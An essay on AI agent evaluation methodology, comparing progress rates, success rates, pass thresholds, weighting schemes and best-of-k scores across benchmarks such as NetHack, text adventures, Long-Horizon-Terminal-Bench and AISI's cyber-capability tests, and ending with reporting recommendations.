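If partial progress is a sign of future success, newer models should do best on the kinds of task where their predecessors made the most progress. Ma and colleagues didn't test this, but they ran two generations of Meta's Llama models under the same conditions, so their results allow a small test. In four environments, neither Llama2-70b nor Llama2-13b finished any tasks. The table shows how far they got and how many tasks the most similar Llama 3 models finished.

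| Environment | Llama2-70b progress | Llama3-70b success | Llama2-13b progress | Llama3-8b success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 48.3% | 36.7% | 35.1% | 0% |
| To-do lists and spreadsheets | 38.6% | 30.0% | 29.3% | 0% |
| Jericho | 7.8% | 5.0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| ScienceWorld | 2.6% | 7.8% | 1.1% | 10.0% |

The prediction works well for the larger models. Llama3-70b finished about a third of the tasks in the two environments where Llama2-70b had made a lot of progress, and few in the other two. But the prediction fails for the smaller models. Llama3-8b finished no tasks where Llama2-13b had made the most progress, and succeeded only in ScienceWorld, where Llama2-13b had made almost no progress.

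This may be partly because the first two environments give credit easily, for example for spreadsheet cells that were already filled in. If so, the same progress rate can correspond to different distances from success in different environments. Two pairs of models and four environments are too few for a general conclusion, but they show that high partial credit doesn't guarantee that the next model will finish the task.

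### NetHack, from 1.5% to a win

In the dungeon game NetHack, the player must fetch an amulet from the lowest level and carry it back out. If the character dies, the player has to start again in a new dungeon. When *BALROG* tested language models on NetHack in November 2024, the best of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, reached an average progression of 1.5%. GPT-6 Astra won the game in September 2026.

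The 1.5% is a form of partial credit based on the deepest dungeon level the agent reached, from 1 to 50, and its character's highest experience level, from 1 to 30. *BALROG* uses this measure instead of NetHack's own points because those are a poor guide to how far a player has got.

The suite's overall average gave a very different impression. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the leading models in 2024, both averaged about 32% over the six games. But three of those games, including BabyAI, award only 0 or 100 for each run, so the average combines success rates with partial credit. It also combines games that people can complete in seconds with one that can take them years to master. The 32% average therefore did not show how close a model was to winning NetHack.

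The 2024 and 2026 agents played under very different conditions.

| | *BALROG*, November 2024 | Kenny, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | o1-preview | GPT-6 Astra |
| Memory | The last 16 observations | Files that the agent kept |
| Information | The rules and a list of actions | The game's source code |
| Actions | One at a time | Several at once, with helper programs |
| Result | 1.5% average progression | A win on the third attempt |

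An agent with 16 observations in its prompt soon loses any record of what it saw on earlier dungeon levels, so some of the improvement since 2024 must come from the better conditions. Measuring how much would require running GPT-6 Astra under *BALROG*'s original rules, or o1-preview with files and source code.

The win shows that a score near zero is a poor reason to think success is far away, but it doesn't prove that progression scores are bad at prediction, because the conditions changed. *BALROG* also reported in 2024 that GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it correctly described rotten food as very dangerous when asked. The models knew a good deal about NetHack but failed to use it, and the score didn't reflect that knowledge. In hindsight, the knowledge may have been a better sign of what was possible than a score of 1.5%.

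Partial progress seems to have been more informative near the top of the scale. Kenny reports that GPT-6 Astra came close to winning on its first attempt and won two attempts later with the same general approach. An agent that almost reaches the end has shown most of the skills needed to win, whereas a run that ends on an early level leaves nearly all of them untested.

One win in three attempts is also too little evidence to show how reliably GPT-6 Astra can win, and the model played a dwarven Valkyrie, a sturdy fighter. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes the AI wins up to then as narrow ones that relied on lucky dungeons and "beginner-friendly" characters. The criticism is fair, although Ryan, Khan and Wilson have a reason to play down other results because they work for Antithesis, a software-testing company, and are promoting its own system. They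 say the system finds a winning path in nearly 80% of dungeons within five minutes. Searching for a path that wins a given dungeon is a different task from playing a single game in which death is permanent, even though both are called winning NetHack.

### A ten-room dungeon, month by month

The record is more detailed for the custom dungeon that Claude Opus 5 finished in August 2026, because the dungeon's creator also described the failed attempts. A crank in another part of the dungeon turns its rotating room, and each turn opens some passages and closes others.

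In June, derekjames reported in *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* that models up to Claude Opus 4.8 did very badly at the crank puzzle, even though the software around the model kept a map and made the agent write down and test hypotheses. The agents often wrongly thought that the crank changed the exits of the room they were in. A few got through the rotating room by luck. The post concluded that the dungeon would remain a useful test.

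In July there were signs of change. In *Testing Fable 5 on Text Adventure Games*, derekjames compared two models on the crank puzzle. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got through and worked out why the passage had opened, but it didn't record the link in its diagram of causes and effects. It needed that link whenever it had to turn the crank again. Claude Fable 5 recorded the link correctly. This was a single run, and derekjames calls the result thin. Fable 5 later worked out the crank in two of three runs but never finished the dungeon. Claude Opus 5 then finished it in 76 turns. A perfect solution takes 48.

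Suppose an evaluator had divided the dungeon into five equal subgoals: passing the rotating room, finding each of the three keys and unlocking the exit. An agent that got through the room by luck in June and Fable 5 in July would each have earned 0.2 for it. The score would not have shown that Fable 5 now understood the crank, which was the change that mattered. In this case, the agent's notes predicted later success better than its position in the dungeon did.

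The evidence is limited because one person ran a handful of games and kept adjusting the software. Still, the June forecast is a useful warning. The creator had watched the agents closely for months and seen partial successes, and expected the test to last, but it lasted only about two more months.

### Smooth scores and sudden success

Jumps like these are part of an older debate about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent. If abilities appear without warning, no test of today's models can show which abilities the next ones will have.

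In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the scoring rule produces many of these jumps. In arithmetic, for example, if an answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that improves steadily at single digits will score near zero for a long time and then climb quickly. When they rescored GPT-3 models' answers by how many pieces of text would have to change to make each one correct, most of the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. They found that small models that seemed to score zero were slightly better than chance when the test had enough questions. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

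The same reasoning also holds for agents. The next table applies the chain model, in which a run stops at the first subgoal it misses, to a task with ten subgoals.

| Chance of meeting each subgoal | Progress rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 23% | 3% |
| 80% | 36% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 76% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

As the chance of meeting each subgoal rises from 50% to 80%, the progress rate more than triples, but the success rate reaches only 11%. A researcher who tracked progress would see the improvement much earlier. The success rate then rises to 90% as the chance goes from 80% to 99%, which looks sudden if only a few models fall in that range.

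One reply is that the sudden curve is the one people care about. Wei argued in 2023 that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 is of little use. For an agent that has to put an egg in the microwave, the jump from almost never finishing to usually finishing is real, whatever its cause. Schaeffer and colleagues don't deny this, but they claim that the underlying skill improves predictably, so a suitable score could have given a warning.

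A second reply disputes that claim. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of several sizes and compared their test results with how well they predicted text. On some tests, the models stayed at chance level until their text prediction passed a certain threshold, and then began to improve. The threshold remained even when the score gave partial credit for assigning more probability to the right answer.

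Text games can have such thresholds too, and partial credit can also jump if one puzzle is much harder than the rest. In the ten-room dungeon, an agent that can't work out the crank has little chance of reaching the puzzles beyond it. Its progress rate would stay low while its other skills improved, and could rise steeply once it understood the crank. The table above leaves out this case because it assumes that all ten subgoals are equally hard and that the agent gets better at all of them together.

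An average over many tasks can also rise smoothly when scores on the individual tasks jump. Suppose a benchmark has 100 games, each with one puzzle that a model either understands or doesn't. If every new model solves a few more puzzles, the average rises steadily, even though each game goes from failure to success in a single step. One could predict next year's average fairly well from this trend, but not which games the next model will finish.

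Schaeffer and colleagues' larger tests suggest that collecting more results can also reveal improvement early, without partial credit. Ma and colleagues used 20 Jericho tasks, and an agent with a 1% chance of finishing each one would finish none of them 82% of the time. With 500 runs, it would finish at least one more than 99% of the time. The extra runs cost more, but evaluators don't have to decide how much credit to give an unfinished game.

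## Thresholds, weights and reporting

Evaluators often use progress scores to pass or fail a run or to rank models. They need a pass mark or a set of weights to do this, and their choice can change which agent ranks higher.

Suppose two agents each make ten attempts at a task with five equal subgoals. Agent A finishes four runs and meets only one subgoal in each of the other six, so its progress rate is 52% and its success rate is 40%. Agent B meets three subgoals in every run and never finishes, so its progress rate is 60% and its success rate is 0%. If a run passes with at least 50% progress, Agent B leads by 100% to 40%. If the threshold is 70%, Agent A leads by 40% to 0% on the same runs.

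### Pass marks

Some benchmarks use low pass marks. *AgencyBench* (2026) scores each task from 0 to 10 and requires a 6 to pass, so Agent B would pass every time.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, set a much higher mark for 46 long jobs at a command line, such as repairing a data pipeline or reproducing a published experiment. When a run ends, a scoring program gives each subtask k a score rₖ from 0 to 1 and combines the scores:

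R = Σₖ wₖrₖ / Σₖ wₖ

The weights wₖ are equal by default, but the final goal can have a larger weight. A run passes if R is at least 0.95. Li and colleagues tested 17 models on all 46 tasks, a total of 782 runs. They also counted how many runs would have passed at other thresholds.

| Pass mark | Share of runs that pass |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.5% |
| 0.75 | 17.9% |
| 0.85 | 15.1% |
| 0.95 | 6.4% |
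| 1 | 3.2% |

Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 1 halves the pass rate. The strongest model, Grok 4.5, passed 13 tasks at 0.95 and nine at 1. Two models passed no tasks at 0.95, and ten passed none at 1.

A pass mark of 0.95 leaves little room for error. If a task has K equal subtasks that an agent either completes or doesn't, missing one lowers the score by 1/K, so an agent can miss one and still pass only if there are at least 20. Li and colleagues use a small set of subtasks per task, so runs that scored between 0.95 and 1 probably lost credit on subtasks graded on a sliding scale, such as how closely a reproduced figure matches the original. A small error in a figure may not matter, but a 3% error in a payroll would.

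Any pass threshold also produces near misses. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks at 0.95, but one of its runs scored 0.94 and three scored about 0.9. Its average score was 0.25, close to the 0.27 of GPT-5.4, which passed one task. The correlation between the models' rankings by pass rate and by average score was 0.74, compared with 0.97 for the success and progress rates of the 2024 models in the previous section, so the choice of measure matters more on these tasks.

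### Completion bonuses

Halving the score of unfinished runs, as *TheAgentCompany* does, amounts to reserving half of the credit for finishing:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × S

Here S is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. Under this formula, agent A scores 46% and agent B scores 30%, even though A has the lower progress rate.

The size of the bonus depends on a judgement about how much an unfinished task is worth. If b is the share of credit reserved for finishing, an agent's average score is (1 − b) times its progress rate plus b times its success rate. Agent A scores higher than agent B when b is more than one sixth.

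A heavier weight on the last subgoal has a similar effect. If the last of the five subgoals is worth more than a third of the score and the others share the rest equally, agent A leads. But the end of the task doesn't always get extra weight. In the database repair from *Beyond pass@1*, the last subtask earns only 0.20.

Readers can remove a bonus if they know the success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the 2025 results of *TheAgentCompany*, scored 39.3% and finished 30.3% of the tasks. The score is the average of the success rate and the progress rate without the bonus, so the model's progress rate was 48.3%. Its failed runs averaged 26% progress.

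### Requirements that partial credit can't replace

In some benchmarks, partial credit cannot make up for a missing requirement. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Mind2Act World, a set of 30 simulated robot tasks. A run earns the full 100 points only if it meets every final requirement. In one task, the robot carries loose balls on a tray, and the run fails if any ball leaves its marked circle, even if the ball rolls back.

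This rule prevents a failed run from counting as a success, but it doesn't prevent reversals in the averages. Ten of the tasks mainly test memory, ten test physical precision, and ten test both together. Huang and colleagues give the combined tasks half of the weight in the overall score. Two robot-control models, X-VLA and π0.5, then change places:

| Measure | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, all runs equal | 7.0% | 6.4% |
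| Success rate, combined tasks worth half | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| Partial score, all groups equal | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| Partial score, combined tasks worth half | 6.2 | 7.6 |

The first and last rows are the published results, and the middle two follow from the scores for each group. Either partial credit or the weights alone would have reversed the order. X-VLA succeeded mostly on tasks that require physical precision, so it does worse by comparison when those tasks count for less. The gaps are small, and neither order is much evidence of which model is better in general.

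*WebArena-Pro* applies a similar idea within a task. If a checklist item fails, the items that depend on it fail too. Suppose a task has five items, each of which requires the one before. An agent that misses only the second gets 0.2 instead of 0.8. The rule makes sense when later work is useless without the earlier step, as when an agent puts an unwashed egg in the microwave, but it is too harsh when a person could easily supply the missing step.

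*Bank-World* gives zero to any run that fails a mandatory requirement, but its average scores and full-completion rates still rank two models differently. On 25 tasks with no further instructions from the user, Gemini 4 Argon had a higher average score than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.513 against 0.438), but Opus fully completed more runs (42.0% against 38.5%).

Out of 200 runs, Gemini had 28 with partial credit, averaging about 0.91, while Opus had only four. Gemini's lead therefore comes from runs that were almost complete and had no mandatory failure. This is better evidence of useful work than partial credit usually is, because the zero rule has already excluded the runs with the most serious faults.

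### Strict and loose averages

Long tasks often have checkpoints that each contain several smaller steps. An evaluator can give credit for a checkpoint only when every step in it is correct, or give credit for each correct step. Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, report both for KNOWS, a set of 110 tasks in which agents research a topic online and produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. If a task has C checkpoints, and checkpoint j has nⱼ steps of which cⱼ are correct, the scores are:

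- strict average = the number of checkpoints with cⱼ = nⱼ, divided by C
- loose average = (1/C) Σⱼ cⱼ/nⱼ
- step fraction = Σⱼ cⱼ / Σⱼ nⱼ

Suppose a slide-deck task has two checkpoints. The agent completes both steps for the title slide but only four of the eight steps for the remaining slides. The strict average is 0.5, the loose average is 0.75 and the step fraction is 0.6. The run counts as a failure in the success rate. The step fraction is lower than the loose average because the half-finished checkpoint has more steps and so gets more weight.

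The best agent, Perplexity's Comet browser running Claude Opus 4.7, scored 70.0% on the loose average, 64.7% on the step fraction and 35.4% on the strict average. It finished three of the 110 tasks (2.7%). Gill and colleagues show one of its slide decks, which scored 0.54 on the loose average and 0.14 on the strict average. They judge the deck practically unusable because of its messy layout, so in this case the strict average is much closer to how a user would rate it.

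The strict and loose averages can also rank agents differently. GPT-5.5, reading web pages as text, had a higher strict average than Claude Opus 4.7, which used screenshots in the same software (20.6% to 16.7%). Claude had the higher loose average, but the gap was too small to mean much (42.5% to 41.9%).

A strict rule, however, magnifies scoring errors. An expert who checked 100 of the scoring program's decisions agreed with 82 of them. Tasks average about 25 steps. If the program wrongly rejected one correct step in 20, it would record a perfect 25-step run as complete only 28% of the time, while the average step fraction of such runs would still be 95%. Some of the gap between 2.7% and 64.7% could therefore come from scoring errors, though they can't explain the unusable slide deck.

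The gap is smaller when a task has fewer parts. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested agents on conversations with three requests each, such as finding out when a game is on and then answering two follow-up questions. The best agent resolved 69.6% of the requests but resolved all three in only 39.8% of the conversations. If its failures had been independent, that second figure would have been about 34%, so the failures were somewhat concentrated in the same conversations.

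### The best of several runs

Agents can do well in one attempt and badly in the next, so evaluators often run each task several times. Chong and colleagues report the best progress in k runs. For each task, they take the highest score the agent reached in any of them, and then average over the tasks:

best-of-k progress = average over tasks of max(p₁, p₂, …, pₖ)

Here p₁ is the agent's progress in the first run, p₂ its progress in the second, and so on. In the two-agent example, agent A's best score in ten runs is 100% and agent B's is 60%. Chong and colleagues also define a version in which an agent passes a task if any of its runs reaches a pass mark. With a mark of 0.5, both agents would pass.

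Best-of-k scores quickly stop distinguishing between agents. On the easier airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.95 progress and Mistral Large averaged 0.65 when the simulated customer was an expert user. Both scored 1.00 when only the best of 20 runs counted.

The researchers also scored a separate set of conversations by the benchmark's original rule. Mistral Large completed every task at least once in 20 attempts, but it completed no task every time. Four randomly chosen attempts at a task would all have succeeded only 16% of the time.

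Taking the maximum can also select for judging errors. If a judge wrongly accepts a missed subgoal in 5% of runs, it has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 runs. The best-of-20 score will include the mistake, whereas an average would hardly change.

The best run is still the right one to report when someone can easily identify it. A programmer with a good set of tests can run an agent 20 times and keep the version that passes. An airline customer gets only one conversation, so the average and the share of tasks the agent completes every time matter more. In *Bank-World*, Claude Opus 5.5 completed six of the 25 tasks in all eight attempts. Gemini 4 Argon completed 19 tasks at least once, but none in all eight attempts.

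### Milestones in dangerous-capability tests

When people decide whether to rely on an agent, overrating it is the more serious mistake. With a pass mark of 0.5, agent B would count as always succeeding, even though it never finishes. In tests of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack, underrating the agent can be worse. An agent that gets through 30 of 32 steps in every run has a success rate of zero, but a slightly better model, or a person who can do the last two steps, might complete the attack. In such a test, agent B could be the more worrying of the two.

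Early tests involved some judgement about how close an agent was to success. Google's report *Gemini* (2023) describes tests of whether agents could acquire resources and improve themselves, and concludes that the agents were not "close to succeeding" on most tasks. Milestones make such a judgement easier to check. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided long tasks into milestones, so that failed attempts still gave information about how far an agent could get.

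The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) now reports both completed runs and the average number of steps completed. One of its tests is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. A chart plots the average number of steps completed against tokens used, with a shaded band showing the range from the worst run to the best.

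The same post shows that a model can score zero on a task that its next version sometimes completes. No model had completed AISI's other simulated attack until the newer version of Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts. AISI points out that the improvement came from a later iteration of the same model.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* added named milestones to the chart, with ten runs for most models and a limit of 100 million tokens per run. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI warns that the curve can't show whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or can't keep a long plan going. Testers could test this by starting a new run at the step where the model stalled. If the model then completes that step, the problem was probably the number of steps before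 it.

Step counts would be an imperfect measure of danger even if every step were equally difficult. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so even a complete run doesn't show that the model could attack a well-protected company. But AISI expects that recent models would get further with more than 100 million tokens, so the token limit may make them look weaker than they are.

### What to report

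No single rule suits all of these purposes, so evaluators should publish several measures and let readers choose. The measures below cover the main ways a progress rate can mislead.

| What to report | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Success rate | Mistaking started work for finished work |
| Progress rate | Treating all agents that finish nothing as equal |
| Failed-run progress | Mixing complete runs with early failures |
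| Floor score | Giving credit for what an idle agent would achieve |
| Share of runs that reach each subgoal | Missing the step where agents get stuck |
| Final-state score | Giving credit for work the agent later undid |
| Harm | Ranking a destructive agent above a careful one |
| Step budget | Comparing runs that had different limits |
| Uncertainty over tasks | Mistaking a lucky choice of tasks for ability |

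The share of runs that reach each subgoal takes little space to report and helps developers see where their agents fail. If the five subgoals in the example have a fixed order, and all of agent A's runs meet the first but only 40% meet each of the other four, then agent A often fails at the second subgoal but never after it. All of agent B's runs meet the first three subgoals, and none meets the fourth. Agent A's developer should work on the second subgoal and agent B's on the fourth, which neither could learn from the average progress rates of 52% and 60%.

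Evaluators should also report how many runs reached the step budget. Li and colleagues sorted 660 failed runs by how they ended and found that 518 had run out of time, usually after 90 minutes. These runs were mostly far from complete, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. In another 14 runs, the agent had a score of at least 0.75 when it stopped by itself, wrongly judging the task complete. More time might help the runs that timed out, but the 14 that stopped too early call for better checking.

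Evaluators most often get uncertainty wrong by treating repeated runs of one task as if they were separate tasks. In *Bank-World*, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 42% of 200 runs, made up of eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. An agent that can do a task once can often do it again, so *Bank-World* draws many random samples of the 25 tasks, keeping each task's eight attempts together, and recalculates the result each time. This gives a range from 26.5% to 58.0%, more than twice as wide as the margin of about seven points either way that 200 independent tasks would give. The reversal between Gemini and Opus could therefore easily be due to the choice of tasks.

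Huang and colleagues calculate their intervals over runs and say that these leave out variation between tasks. For agent A, which succeeded in four of ten runs, the same method gives a range of 17% to 69% for the success rate. For agent B, which succeeded in none of ten, the range is 0% to 28%. If all ten runs were attempts at the same task, even these wide ranges don't measure how either agent would do on another task.

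Evaluators should choose any pass mark before they see the results, because afterwards they can pick the one that favours a particular model. Publishing the score of every run also helps, because readers can then apply a stricter or looser mark and see whether the ranking changes.
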